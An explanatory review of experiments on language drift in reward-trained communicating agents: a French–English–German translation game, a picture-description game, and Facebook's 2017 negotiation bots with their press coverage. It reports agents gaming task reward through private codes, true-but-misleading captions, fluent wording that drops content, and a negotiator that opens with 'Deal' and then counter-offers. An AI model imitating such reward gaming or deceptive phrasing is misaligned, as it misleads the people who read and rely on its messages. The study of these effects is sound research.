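Under task reward alone, German BLEU rose by about 8 points and English BLEU fell by almost 15, to less than half its starting value.

The pair gained little from changing its English. With the first agent frozen, its messages did not change, but the German-writing agent still improved by 6 points by getting used to captions and to its partner's mistakes. Training the first agent as well raised the German score by only about 2 more points and caused all of the loss of English.

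The drifted pair also did worse at the task than every pair whose reward included the language model. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's proof that a limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach, because the proof concerns the best possible model and these agents were far from it. A network trained directly from French to German on the same captions scored 30.73. The English-writing agent chooses from about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, so training with REINFORCE means searching some $4\times10^{51}$ possible twelve-token messages by trial and error. A reward for plausible English steers the search away from nearly all of them. The learning method also seems to have mattered. When Lu and colleagues re-ran the game with the Gumbel softmax estimator, which gives the first agent a more direct error signal, an unconstrained pair reached a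 German BLEU of 27.11, but its English still collapsed.

Adding a language model trained on Wikipedia recovered about 9 of the 15 lost points of English, and the two caption-trained models recovered more than 12. Agents using the model trained on all three sources drifted further than those using captions alone, even though that model had the most text, so the similarity of the text mattered more than its quantity for limiting drift.

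Adding the pictures to the language model raised English BLEU by a further 2 points with the Wikipedia model and by 1.1 to 1.2 points with the others. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs of the same version. Lee and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant for all four language models, but their test compared one run of each version, sentence by sentence. It therefore shows that those two runs differed, not that the method would do better again with new seeds. The better evidence is that English BLEU rose in all four comparisons.

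Part of the gain may also come from caption-like wording rather than grounding. Multi30k extends Flickr30k, so the retrieval model was trained on English captions from the same collection that the game used, and it could have favoured caption-like wording as well as the right content. That would fit the larger gain with the Wikipedia model, the only one of the four trained without captions.

The picture term alone raised English BLEU only slightly, from 12.38 to 14.20. Lee and colleagues attribute the small gain to BLEU measuring mainly surface form. If so, the messages may have kept more of their content while remaining broken English, but this can't be confirmed from the score.

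### A drifted message, word by word

The French sentence "un vieil homme vêtu d'une veste noire regarde sur la table" has the human English caption "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". The agent trained only on task reward wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". Its partner translated this into German meaning "an older man in a black shirt looks at the table".

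| Message | Human caption | Fault | German output, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | an | structural: wrong form of the article | an |
| old | old | none | older |
| teaching | man | semantic, or a missing word | man |
| black | wearing a black jacket | structural, with lost content | in a black shirt |
| watching | is looking | structural: no "is"; the meaning is close | looks |
| on the table | on the table | none | at the table |
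| table (five more times) | – | structural: repetition | – |

Most of the faults are structural, and a reader can work out the meaning despite several of them. "Teaching" is harder to classify. The two agents may have come to use it for "man", which would be semantic drift. Or the first agent may have replaced "man" with a stray word, and the second may have written "mann" because the old people in black who look at tables in captions are often men. One sentence is not enough to tell which happened. That would require counting how often "teaching" appears where the human caption has "man", and Lee and colleagues do not report this count.

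The missing jacket fits neither label well. No word has changed its meaning, but the jacket is missing from the message, so the German-writing agent had to guess what was black, and it guessed a shirt. Some oddities in drifted English are therefore losses that hurt the task as well, rather than parts of a working code. The partner guesses what is missing from its knowledge of what captions usually contain.

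In another example, the drifted English kept a detail that the German translation needed and fluent English left out. The French caption describes a "joueur de football américain" (American football player), but the human English caption has only "a football player". In German, a "Footballspieler" plays American football and a "Fußballspieler" plays soccer. The agent trained on task reward alone wrote "a player football american football american", and its partner correctly produced "footballspieler". The agent trained with the language model and the pictures wrote "a football player in white and red", and its partner produced "fußballspieler", the wrong sport. The drifted pair made other errors in the same sentence, such as turning the coach into a second player. Keeping the type of football can still earn reward despite the clumsy wording, but BLEU counts the extra "american" as an error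 because the human English caption doesn't have it.

### When "punk" meant "child"

The clearest change of meaning came from an agent trained on task reward alone. For "a child sitting on a rock formation", it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Its partner produced "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen" (a child is sitting on a rock), which matches the human German caption word for word.

Lee and colleagues found that the agent used "punk" for 15 (43%) of the 35 human captions in the Multi30k development set that contain the word "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have made the connection during the game. The count doesn't show what the agent wrote in the other 20 cases or how often it wrote "punk" when there was no child.

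In the two-bird signalling game, two words swap meanings, and each is needed to name one of the birds. "Punk" was probably seldom needed in the captions, where punks must be rare. An agent could use it for children without creating much confusion about anything else, and since the partner was learning too, the new use would soon have earned as much reward as the old one.

A second message shows that the partner can recover some meaning from badly garbled English. For "a toddler is sitting at a table eating a snack", the agent wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The partner's German output means "a child sits at a table and reads a book". The partner recovered the child and the table, the latter apparently from "airline", but it lost the snack and seems to have made up the book.

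Someone who read only the English would think both messages were about a punk. Repairing the grammar would make this worse, because a reader would have no reason to doubt "a punk is sitting on a rock". Lee and colleagues saw fewer swaps of this kind with the language-model reward, and none when the reward also included the pictures.

### Fluent English that carries less of the meaning

Lee and colleagues also scored all the messages with a language model trained on WikiText103. The agents trained with only the language-model reward wrote slightly more probable English than those also trained with the pictures, but their English BLEU was lower, so their messages had moved further from the meaning of the captions. A researcher who used only the fluency score would have picked the agents that kept less of the meaning. The score was also a poor test of whether the language-model reward had worked,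 at least for the version whose reward came from a Wikipedia model, because those agents had been trained to meet almost the same standard.

Lee and colleagues measured which classes of words the language-model reward restored. They checked whether each word in a human English text also appeared in the agent's translation, using the IWSLT talks rather than the captions.

| Word class | Task reward | Task and language model | Task, language model and pictures |
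|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners ("a", "the") | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

With the language-model reward, the agent used function words and full stops again. Scores for nouns, verbs and adverbs hardly changed, and the agent produced fewer of the right adjectives than under task reward alone. Adding the pictures improved the scores in every row, with the largest gains for adjectives and verbs. A synonym counts as a miss. The table has no column for the agents before the game, so it compares the rewards but does not show how much each agent had lost.

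The fall in adjectives makes sense because the extra reward favours probable sentences, and adding an adjective can make a sentence less probable. Suppose "black" has a probability of 0.02 after "a", and the rest of the sentence is equally probable with or without it. Including "black" then lowers $\log p_{\text{LM}}$ by 3.9. If the German-writing agent gives "schwarzen" (black) a probability of 0.9 when the message contains "black" and 0.2 when it doesn't, including the word also raises the task reward by 1.5. The agent therefore gets more total reward by leaving "black" out whenever $\beta_{\text{LM}}$ is above about 0.38. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened with the old man at the table. With the language-model reward, the agent wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the German translation omitted the colour too. With the addition of the picture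 reward, which favours words that make the right picture easier to find, the agent wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

The message about the colourless jacket also ends in a full stop and two stray quotation marks. Quotation marks are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions, and agents trained with this reward used them far too often. In a ranking of these agents' most frequent tokens, the quotation mark comes second, after "the", while in human text it comes near the bottom of the list.

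Task reward alone and the added language-model reward distorted word frequencies in opposite directions. Under task reward alone, the agent used the most frequent words too little, perhaps, as Lee and colleagues suggest, because such words do little to tell one caption from another. Its vocabulary on the Multi30k development set grew to 3,197 different tokens, more than the 3,046 in the human captions. However, it often repeated itself within a message, where only 65% of its tokens were distinct, compared with 91% in the human captions. With the language-model reward, the agent used frequent words too much and its vocabulary shrank to 2,438. This is to be expected, because the reward always favours the more probable word rather than words in their natural proportions. The agents with both extra terms stayed closest to the word frequencies they had before the game, with 2,550 different tokens,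 84% of them distinct within a message.

### How far the evidence reaches

One game cannot establish Lee and colleagues' view that their findings apply generally to language generators that learn by policy gradient. Their agents were small recurrent networks, with a single layer of 256 units in each translator. Each message was handled separately, so the German-writing agent could not ask what "a broken" was, and the first agent never had to deal with a confused reply. The captions were short descriptions of visible things, which are the easiest to check against a picture, whereas a picture is little help in checking a promise, a reason or a price.

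BLEU is also poor at distinguishing one kind of drift from another. If "man" is replaced with "punk" in the human caption about the old man, eleven of the twelve words still match. A careful paraphrase such as "an elderly gentleman in a dark coat looks at the table" matches on only four of its eleven words, although it means almost the same thing. A fall from 27.18 to 12.38 therefore shows that the English changed a great deal, but not how much of the change was in grammar and how much in meaning.

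Lu and colleagues addressed this by scoring form and meaning separately when they re-ran the game as a test bed for their own training methods. Under task reward alone, with a length cap, English BLEU fell from 29.39 to 23.41, and the average penalty per token from a language model doubled, from 2.49 to 5.04. The share of messages from which an image-retrieval system could pick the right picture out of twenty fell only from 21.9% to 18.9%, so most of the damage in those runs was structural. Without the cap, English BLEU dropped to 14.5 and picture retrieval to 9.7%. The collapse is real, and Lu and colleagues saw it again in their October 2020 follow-up, but its size depends heavily on the learning method and on whether message length is capped.

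Nobody in the original experiment read the English in order to use it. Lu and colleagues later asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations, and the participants preferred the pretrained agent's version to the drifted one in 75% of comparisons when they could see the French, and in 84% when they could not. These preferences are judgements of quality, and a person can prefer one sentence to another without being misled by either. Testing whether people draw the wrong conclusion from a fluent and accurate message requires putting them in the partner's place, as Lazaridou and colleagues did with their picture game.

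## The picture-description game: true sentences that people misread

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether people misread trained speakers. They trained a range of speakers on the two-picture game with a machine listener, then showed human annotators the same pictures and sentences and asked them to pick the target.

### The pictures and the listeners

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with props such as tents, hats and bears. Each scene has about six human captions. Captions of a photograph tend to repeat its most obvious feature, but these mention different characters and actions, so a speaker can choose what to say. Lazaridou and colleagues made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs from the test pictures. The two pictures in a difficult pair look more alike. The results below are for the difficult pairs.

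People first played 50 rounds in each of two conditions to test how much the choice of caption matters. When the speaker could not see the distractor and sent one of the target's captions at random, the listener was right 81% of the time. When the speaker could see both pictures and choose the caption, the listener was right 97% of the time. The captions therefore contain almost everything a speaker needs to win, but a true caption chosen at random often isn't enough.

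The machine listener turns the sentence and each picture into lists of numbers and picks the picture whose numbers best match the sentence's. The fixed listener learned to do this from human captions, chosen by taking the target's caption that shares the fewest words with the distractor's captions.

The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each speaker in the main comparison. They mixed sentences from similar speakers within a session so that annotators would not get used to one speaker's habits. Each of the three groups of speakers had its own session, so a comparison between groups is also a comparison between sessions.

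### The speakers

The simplest speaker is a captioner, a small network that learned from the human captions to describe one picture at a time. With greedy decoding, it writes the most probable word at each step. In another version, it samples 20 captions and sends the most probable one.

Reward fine-tuning starts from this captioner and updates its weights with REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty. The speaker still receives only the target picture, because the captioner was never trained to take a second one as input. It can learn that mentioning hats tends to win, but it cannot detect whether the other picture also has a hat.

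In multi-task training, the speaker learns to caption and to play the game at the same time. It minimises the sum of the game loss and the captioning loss, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on captioning.

Rerankers leave the captioner frozen. It writes 20 candidate captions for the target, and a small extra network that sees both pictures chooses one. The reward updates only this small network, so it can't damage the captioner's grammar. In the *product-of-experts* version, the probability of choosing candidate $s$ is

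$$\pi(s)\;\propto\;f(s\mid \text{target},\text{distractor})\;p_{\text{cap}}(s\mid\text{target})^{\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{cap}}$ is the captioner's own probability for the sentence and $f$ is a learned score for how well the sentence suits this pair. If $\lambda$ is 0, only the learned score counts. The *noisy-channel* version replaces the score with a learned guess about the listener:

$$\pi(s)\;\propto\;q(\text{target}\mid s)\;p_{\text{cap}}(s\mid\text{target})$$

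Here $q$ is the speaker's estimate of the chance that a listener would pick the target after reading $s$. In the earlier example of the woman feeding ducks, using invented numbers, the captioner might give "The woman is wearing a red coat" a probability of 0.30 and "The woman is feeding ducks" 0.20. The coat fits both pictures, so its $q$ should be about 0.5, while the sentence about the ducks might get 0.95. The products are 0.15 and 0.19, so the speaker favours the sentence about the ducks.

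Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, had already built a speaker that chooses descriptions using a simulated listener. Their listener learned from ordinary captions, whereas the noisy-channel speaker's learns from the game's reward.

For comparison, Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a speaker from scratch, with no human text, to send ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Two other speakers need no training and send human captions of the target, chosen either at random or by the fewest-shared-words rule.

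### Success with the partner and with people

The table shows how often each listener picked the target in the difficult pairs. The last column is the joint listener's rate minus the human rate, which the researchers use as a proxy for pragmatic drift.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People | Joint minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code learned from scratch | 98% | – | 50% | +48 |
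| Captioner, greedy | 77% | 73% | 78% | −1 |
| Captioner, best of 20 samples | 78% | 77% | 77% | +1 |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% | +20 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | +10 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% | +23 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% | +21 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% | +11 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% | +13 |
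| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% | −3 |
| Human captions, at random | 74% | 72% | 81% | −7 |
| Human captions, fewest shared words | 73% | 82% | 87% | −14 |

The speaker that learned its own code from scratch does better with its partner than every other speaker, but people who read the code do no better than guessing and are right half the time. This speaker had no English to lose, so its code is not a case of drift, but it shows how well task reward alone can work without any human language.

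People did better with the greedy captioner, which had no reward training, than with the fine-tuned speaker. Without the KL penalty, the speaker scored 5 points higher than the captioner with its joint listener but 16 points lower with people. The penalty reduced the loss with people to 9 points, but it also reduced the gain with the joint listener to 2. The fine-tuned speaker was not shown the distractor, which limited what it could gain, and it had to search by trial and error through a vocabulary of 2,685 words.

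Multi-task training did far better at the game but not with people. Increasing the weight on captioning tenfold did not help people either. They succeeded 71% of the time at the lower weight and 69% at the higher one.

Among speakers that write their own captions, the noisy-channel reranker has the highest success with people, but it has the lowest joint success of the three rerankers. A developer who chose a speaker by its score with its training partner would have picked the multi-task speaker instead, which scores 15 points lower with people. The fixed listener is a better guide, because its successes predicted people's to a statistically significant degree. However, it scored 8 points higher than people did with the speaker fine-tuned with a KL penalty, and lower than people did with both speakers that send human captions.

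The last two rows also show that zero is the wrong baseline for the difference between joint and human success. The speakers in those rows follow fixed rules and send ordinary human captions, so they cannot develop a code, yet people outperform the joint listener by 7 and 14 points because the listener understands captions less well than they do. A pair could therefore develop a fair amount of private code before joint success exceeded human success.

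### Scores for grammar and truth

The table gives $\log p(m)$, the text-only language model's score for structural drift, and $\log p(m\mid i)$, the captioning model's score for semantic drift. Lazaridou and colleagues also counted how many of the message's words (excluding very common ones) and three-word sequences appear in the human captions of the target picture.

| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m given picture) | Word overlap | Three-word overlap |
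|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, greedy | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Multi-task, weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Multi-task, weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
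| Product of experts, λ = 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Without a KL penalty, $\log p(m)$ fell from −8.63 to −442. Even at 25 words, the length of the longest caption, a message with that score would average about −18 per word, which is lower than the captioner's score for a whole sentence. The speaker's message for a camping scene began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. People given such messages still picked the target 62% of the time, presumably because a word like "camping" is sometimes enough to identify the picture.

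The multi-task speaker with the lower captioning weight wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent". Its word overlap, 0.78, is higher than the greedy captioner's, but its three-word overlap is much lower. The speaker mostly used the right words but put them together badly. Its $\log p(m\mid i)$ also fell sharply, as it does for any ungrammatical text.

The product-of-experts speaker with $\lambda=0$ wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues read this as semantic drift, with "tree" standing for "ground". The frozen captioner must have produced the sentence, because the reranker can only choose from its samples. When the captioner makes an occasional mistake, the reward can therefore favour the false sentence if the listener has learned to respond to it. The swap hardly shows in the averages, where this speaker's $\log p(m\mid i)$ is only about one unit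 below the greedy captioner's.

The researchers also tested whether each score differed between messages that people interpreted correctly and those they misread. Word overlap differed for six of the nine speakers that write English, while $\log p(m\mid i)$ differed for none of them. None of the four scores differed for the noisy-channel speaker, which worked best with people. Its remaining failures apparently had little to do with broken grammar or false statements. A true caption that fits both pictures would produce such failures.

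### A speaker that can send only true captions

Lazaridou and colleagues then asked whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds. They replaced the product-of-experts reranker's candidates with human captions of the target picture, up to five per picture. Every message was now fluent and true of the target, so training could change only which caption the speaker sent.

A choice among five captions is enough for a private code, because the listener only needs to know which of the two pictures is the target. Both agents see both pictures, so they can settle on a habit such as sending the caption about Mike when the target is the darker picture.

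In all three versions of the test, the listener learned along with the speaker. The versions differed in how much of the agents' vision could change. Each agent processes images with a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network already trained on photographs. For the earlier reranker results, the researchers had kept this network frozen in both agents.

| What the game's reward could change, besides the listener's reading of messages | Joint listener | People | Joint minus people |
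|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Reranker and the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Reranker and both agents' vision | 96% | 88% | +8 |

As more of the system trained together, the machine pair improved and human listeners got worse. In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess, but the joint listener picked the right picture. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had gained an extra meaning for the pair, perhaps that Mike has a yellow hat, or that the target's pixels are less intense. These are guesses about one example, and they do not report how often the speaker sent a caption that fitted both pictures, which would have been the most direct evidence.

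The human figures alone do not settle the matter. If each rests on 400 independent judgements, as in the main comparison, the standard error of the fall from 92% to 88% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{400}+\frac{0.88\times0.12}{400}}\approx 0.021$$

The fall of 4 points is about 1.9 standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 8 points. Rounding adds doubt, since the unrounded fall could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points. The speaker in the top row also appears to be the same one that scored 93% with people in the main comparison. Each version has only one figure, so it is unclear how much a second training run would differ.

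The joint-minus-human difference grows by 12 points, but 8 of those points come from the joint listener's improvement, and a listener can improve without any private code if its vision improves. In the main comparison, the speaker that follows the fewest-shared-words rule has no weights, so it can't adapt to any listener. Its joint listener, with frozen vision, was right 73% of the time, while the fixed listener, whose vision network had been free to learn from the same speaker's captions, was right 82% of the time. Better vision could therefore explain much or all of the joint listener's gain when its own ResNet began to learn.

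It doesn't so easily explain how the listener overtook people. Suppose people are right whenever a caption fits only the target and guess when it fits both pictures. Their 88% then means that about 24% of the captions fitted both, up from 16% in the top row. To reach 96%, the joint listener would have to be right on at least 83% of these ambiguous captions, where ordinary meaning would get it only 50%. Some human errors were probably oversights rather than wrong guesses, but people scored 97% when another person chose the caption, so oversights are unlikely to account for most of the errors. The listener may also have learned patterns in how people write captions, such as mentioning a hat mainly when it is unusual. A casual reader wouldn't know these patterns, although they aren't specific to this speaker and listener.

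The test therefore gives fair evidence that agents can build a code out of true sentences, but weak evidence about how much this harms people's understanding. Even in the version with the most joint training, people did about as well as with captions chosen by the fewest-shared-words rule (87%) and better than with random captions (81%). Training on task reward had led the speaker to choose more helpful captions, and the further joint training seems to have undone part of that benefit. Lazaridou and colleagues still call pragmatic drift the most severe kind.

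### Conceptual pacts

People also give words extra meanings that outsiders don't share. Lazaridou and colleagues compare the hat sentence to a conceptual pact, a term from the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark for a temporary agreement between two speakers about how to refer to something. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of a visitor who needs to hear "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" the first time, but only "on the patio" the second. In experiments where pairs of people repeatedly describe the same pictures, the descriptions get shorter, and each pair settles on wording that becomes less like that of other pairs.

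A newcomer who overheard "on the patio" might go to the wrong patio. The visitor goes to the right one because they were there when the pact formed and could have asked if anything was unclear. The annotators in the picture game were in the newcomer's position. They had no part in the many rounds of training during which the pact formed, and the researchers had mixed the speakers so that annotators could not learn one speaker's habits.

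Vaduguru and colleagues tested what happens when people do share the history. They trained a speaker based on Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model that takes text and images, in simulated games where the same four pictures kept coming back. Training favored the shortest description that let a machine listener, whose weights stayed fixed, pick the right picture. The speaker then played 20 rounds with a person, who saw the right answer after each guess. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game while people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

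People can therefore understand a message with extra meaning if they have watched that meaning develop and it depends on something people notice. They could probably learn that "Mike has a hat" means the yellow hat, but they would have much more trouble with a code based on pixel intensity.

### Training with a listener that does not learn

If the pact requires two learners, freezing one should prevent it. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers using rewards from the fixed listener.

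| Speaker | People, after training with joint listener | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Multi-task, weight 0.1 | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy channel | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that a fixed listener helps the weaker speakers. It seems to have helped the fine-tuned and product-of-experts speakers, by 6 and 5 points, but the multi-task speaker did slightly worse with people. With 400 judgements per figure, even those two gains would be just under two standard errors. The fine-tuned speaker, at 78%, was still no better for people than the untuned captioner.

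The fixed listener's accuracy also became a less reliable guide to people's accuracy once speakers were trained to increase it. Before retraining, the listener and people were both right 81% of the time with the product-of-experts speaker. Afterwards, the listener was right 93% of the time and people 86%. For the multi-task speaker, the difference grew from zero to 12 points. These speakers had apparently learned phrases that work on this listener but not on people. The noisy-channel speaker showed almost no such difference, perhaps because it always weighs its estimate of the listener's response against the captioner's probability.

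The researchers did not retrain the speaker that chooses among true captions, so it remains unknown whether a fixed listener would have kept that speaker from sending sentences like "Mike has a hat". *Know your audience* (2022) nevertheless kept both of its listeners fixed to avoid pragmatic drift while training a speaker to write captions that one listener understands and the other doesn't.

An image retriever can also use a captioner's captions better than people can, even when the two models were never trained together. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested how often an off-the-shelf retriever could pick the right frame from ten nearly identical video frames. It succeeded 27.9% of the time with captions from an off-the-shelf captioner and 17.4% with captions that people had written to tell the frames apart. On a subset chosen so that the retriever was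 right exactly half the time with machine captions, people given the same captions were right 12.8% of the time, barely above the 10% they would get by guessing. With human captions on the same subset, people were right 54.3% of the time and the retriever 16.3%.

Selecting the subset by the retriever's successes exaggerates the contrast, but the retriever also favors machine captions in the full set. The captioner and the retriever both use CLIP, an image-recognition model, so the captions may reflect details that CLIP picks up and people overlook. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents also shared a starting model, a ResNet. A machine–human difference measured only at the end of training can therefore be mistaken for a convention the agents developed together. The change between versions of the true-captions test is better evidence of such a convention, because people outperformed the machine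 in the version with the least joint training.

### Larger models with frozen listeners

The later experiments with larger models test whether reward from a frozen machine listener produces language that people can use. None of them seems to repeat the true-captions test, or to show people the messages of a speaker and listener that learned together.

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, used REINFORCE to train a captioner to help a frozen retriever find the target among 100 pictures. They then gave people one caption and ten similar pictures. People found the target 47.6% of the time with the trained captioner's captions, 36.2% with the original captioner's and 42.8% with human ones. Yet the trained captions resembled the human ones less than the original captions did. Their BLEU score fell from 7.32 to 3.92, so anyone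 measuring drift by overlap would mistake this improvement for drift. The human captions came from web pages and were often vague out of context. For one picture, both the human and the original captioner wrote "digital art selected for the #", while the trained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

The experiment closest to the original game is Wright and Suhr's *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (September 2026). They trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, to describe one object in a photograph, using REINFORCE, a KL penalty and a frozen listener model that points at the object it identifies from the description. They tested the descriptions on people, who heard them read aloud and clicked on the picture, and on Qwen2.5-VL, a model not used in training.

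| Reward | Qwen2.5-VL | People | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Molmo) | 45.7% | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Listener finds the object | 61.9% | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Each word moves the listener's guess closer | 52.1% | 73.9% | 4.4 |
| Only words up to the listener's first correct guess | 46.2% | 66.8% | 2.0 |

Plain task reward from a frozen listener raised human success by almost 11 points, a much clearer gain than the fixed listener gave in 2020. Results were less consistent when Wright and Suhr used other base models with the same settings, and they suspect that the strength of the KL penalty needed adjusting for each model.

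The two rewards that give credit word by word made descriptions much shorter, which affected people and Qwen differently. When each word had to bring the guess closer, Qwen's success rose by 6.5 points while people's fell by 1.3, a drop that may be noise. The two-word descriptions are stronger evidence of a difference, because people's success fell by more than 8 points and Qwen's didn't fall. Qwen had never trained with the speaker, so a private code between them cannot explain the difference. Very short descriptions evidently left out information that helped people but that Qwen either didn't need or had not been using in the longer ones.

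## Negotiation experiments: broken English, feigned interest and failed deals with people

Unlike the players in the picture game, negotiators want different things, and one can do better if the other misunderstands its goals. *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2022) credits the negotiation experiment of Lewis and colleagues with the first demonstration of language drift. But broken English is only a small part of that experiment, and the agents that negotiated with people wrote ordinary sentences.

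### The 2017 experiment

Lewis and colleagues paid pairs of people online to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items that added up to 10, and every item was worth something to at least one of them. After ten turns they could give up, in which case both scored zero. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues. The pairs reached a deal in 80.1% of them, and the average score was 6.0.

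The agent, a small recurrent network, first learned to predict the messages and final divisions in these dialogues. It then practised in 4,086 simulated negotiations against a frozen agent that had only learned to imitate people. After every four reinforcement updates, the researchers gave it one supervised training step on the human dialogues to keep its language from drifting away from human language.

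They also tested planning, which doesn't change the model's weights. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best average result. In the table, the agent's score comes first in each pair, and a failed negotiation counts as zero unless the column is labeled otherwise.

| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Deals with it | Score against people | Deals with people | Score against people, completed deals only |
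|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

In negotiations with people, the agent trained with reinforcement learning averaged 4.3 points and the imitation agent averaged 4.7, counting failed negotiations. Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning beats imitation with people is true only of completed deals. Adding planning raised the trained agent's average to 4.6, above its human partners' 4.2 but just below the imitation agent's score. Planning without reinforcement learning was the only change that raised the imitation agent's average with people.

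The deals failed mainly because the agents bargained too hard. With people, the agent that combined both methods took 7.2 turns per dialogue, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent, and it often rephrased the same demand. The frozen partner tended to give in, but people often preferred to end the negotiation with nothing.

The agent with both methods therefore reached a deal 37 percentage points more often with the imitation agent than with people. This gap needn't involve any misunderstanding, because a person can understand a demand for all the hats and still refuse it. In the picture game, a similar gap could point to a private code.

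The messages that opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer are a better candidate for pragmatic drift. Lewis and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that such openings usually come near the end of the human dialogues, when the other side rarely keeps bargaining. A partner that has learned this pattern may accept whatever follows the phrase, whereas a person notices the contradiction. The paper doesn't report how often the agent did this or how often it worked.

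### What the rise in perplexity means

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. After reinforcement learning, the agent's perplexity on the test dialogues rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

The perplexity is measured on human dialogues, so it shows how well the agent predicts what people write, not how natural its own messages are. Lewis and colleagues caution that the rise may reflect different strategic decisions about what to say rather than worse language. A rough calculation supports this. If people concede in half of their turns, but the trained agent expects to concede in only one turn in ten and its wording is otherwise unchanged, its prediction error rises by about 0.51 nats per turn. A human turn averages 7.6 words, so this is about 0.067 nats per word, which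 would raise the perplexity from 5.47 to 5.85. These rates are invented and rather extreme, but the calculation shows that a change of strategy could produce almost the whole rise.

A second measure shows no drift away from human language. Lewis and colleagues had each agent rank 2,083 distinct human messages by how well they suited a given point in the dialogue, then recorded the rank of the message the person actually sent. The average rank was 521.8 for the imitation agent and 517.6 for the reward-trained agent, where lower is more human-like. Planning raised the average above 840 for both, but it doesn't change the weights, so the increase must come from the choice of what to say. The researchers also read the new sentences their model produced and found nearly all of them fluent, which, together with the rankings, leaves little sign of structural drift in the agents that met people.

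### The bots' "secret language"

The broken English came from runs in which both agents learned, before Lewis and colleagues froze one of them. They describe these runs in one sentence of the paper, and in Facebook's announcement of the research they add only that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". Neither account includes an example of that language.

The famous example reached the public through the press. Facebook announced its negotiating bots on 14 June 2017, according to the news report *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), and by 19 June The Next Web (2017) had printed an exchange between two bots called Bob and Alice. Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* quotes the exchange, in which Bob writes "you i i i everything else" and Alice writes "balls have zero to me" followed by many more repetitions of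 "to me".

At the end of July, headlines claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down, as in International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking*. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's five authors, objected in a post on 31 July. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) reports that he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" because it confused changing an experiment's parameters with shutting down an AI. Kahn (2026), who interviewed Batra for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, writes that the researchers adjusted the parameters because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and that they continued the work.

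The dates support Batra. More than six weeks before the headlines, the paper had already described the frozen partner, the supervised updates, and negotiations between the resulting agents and people.

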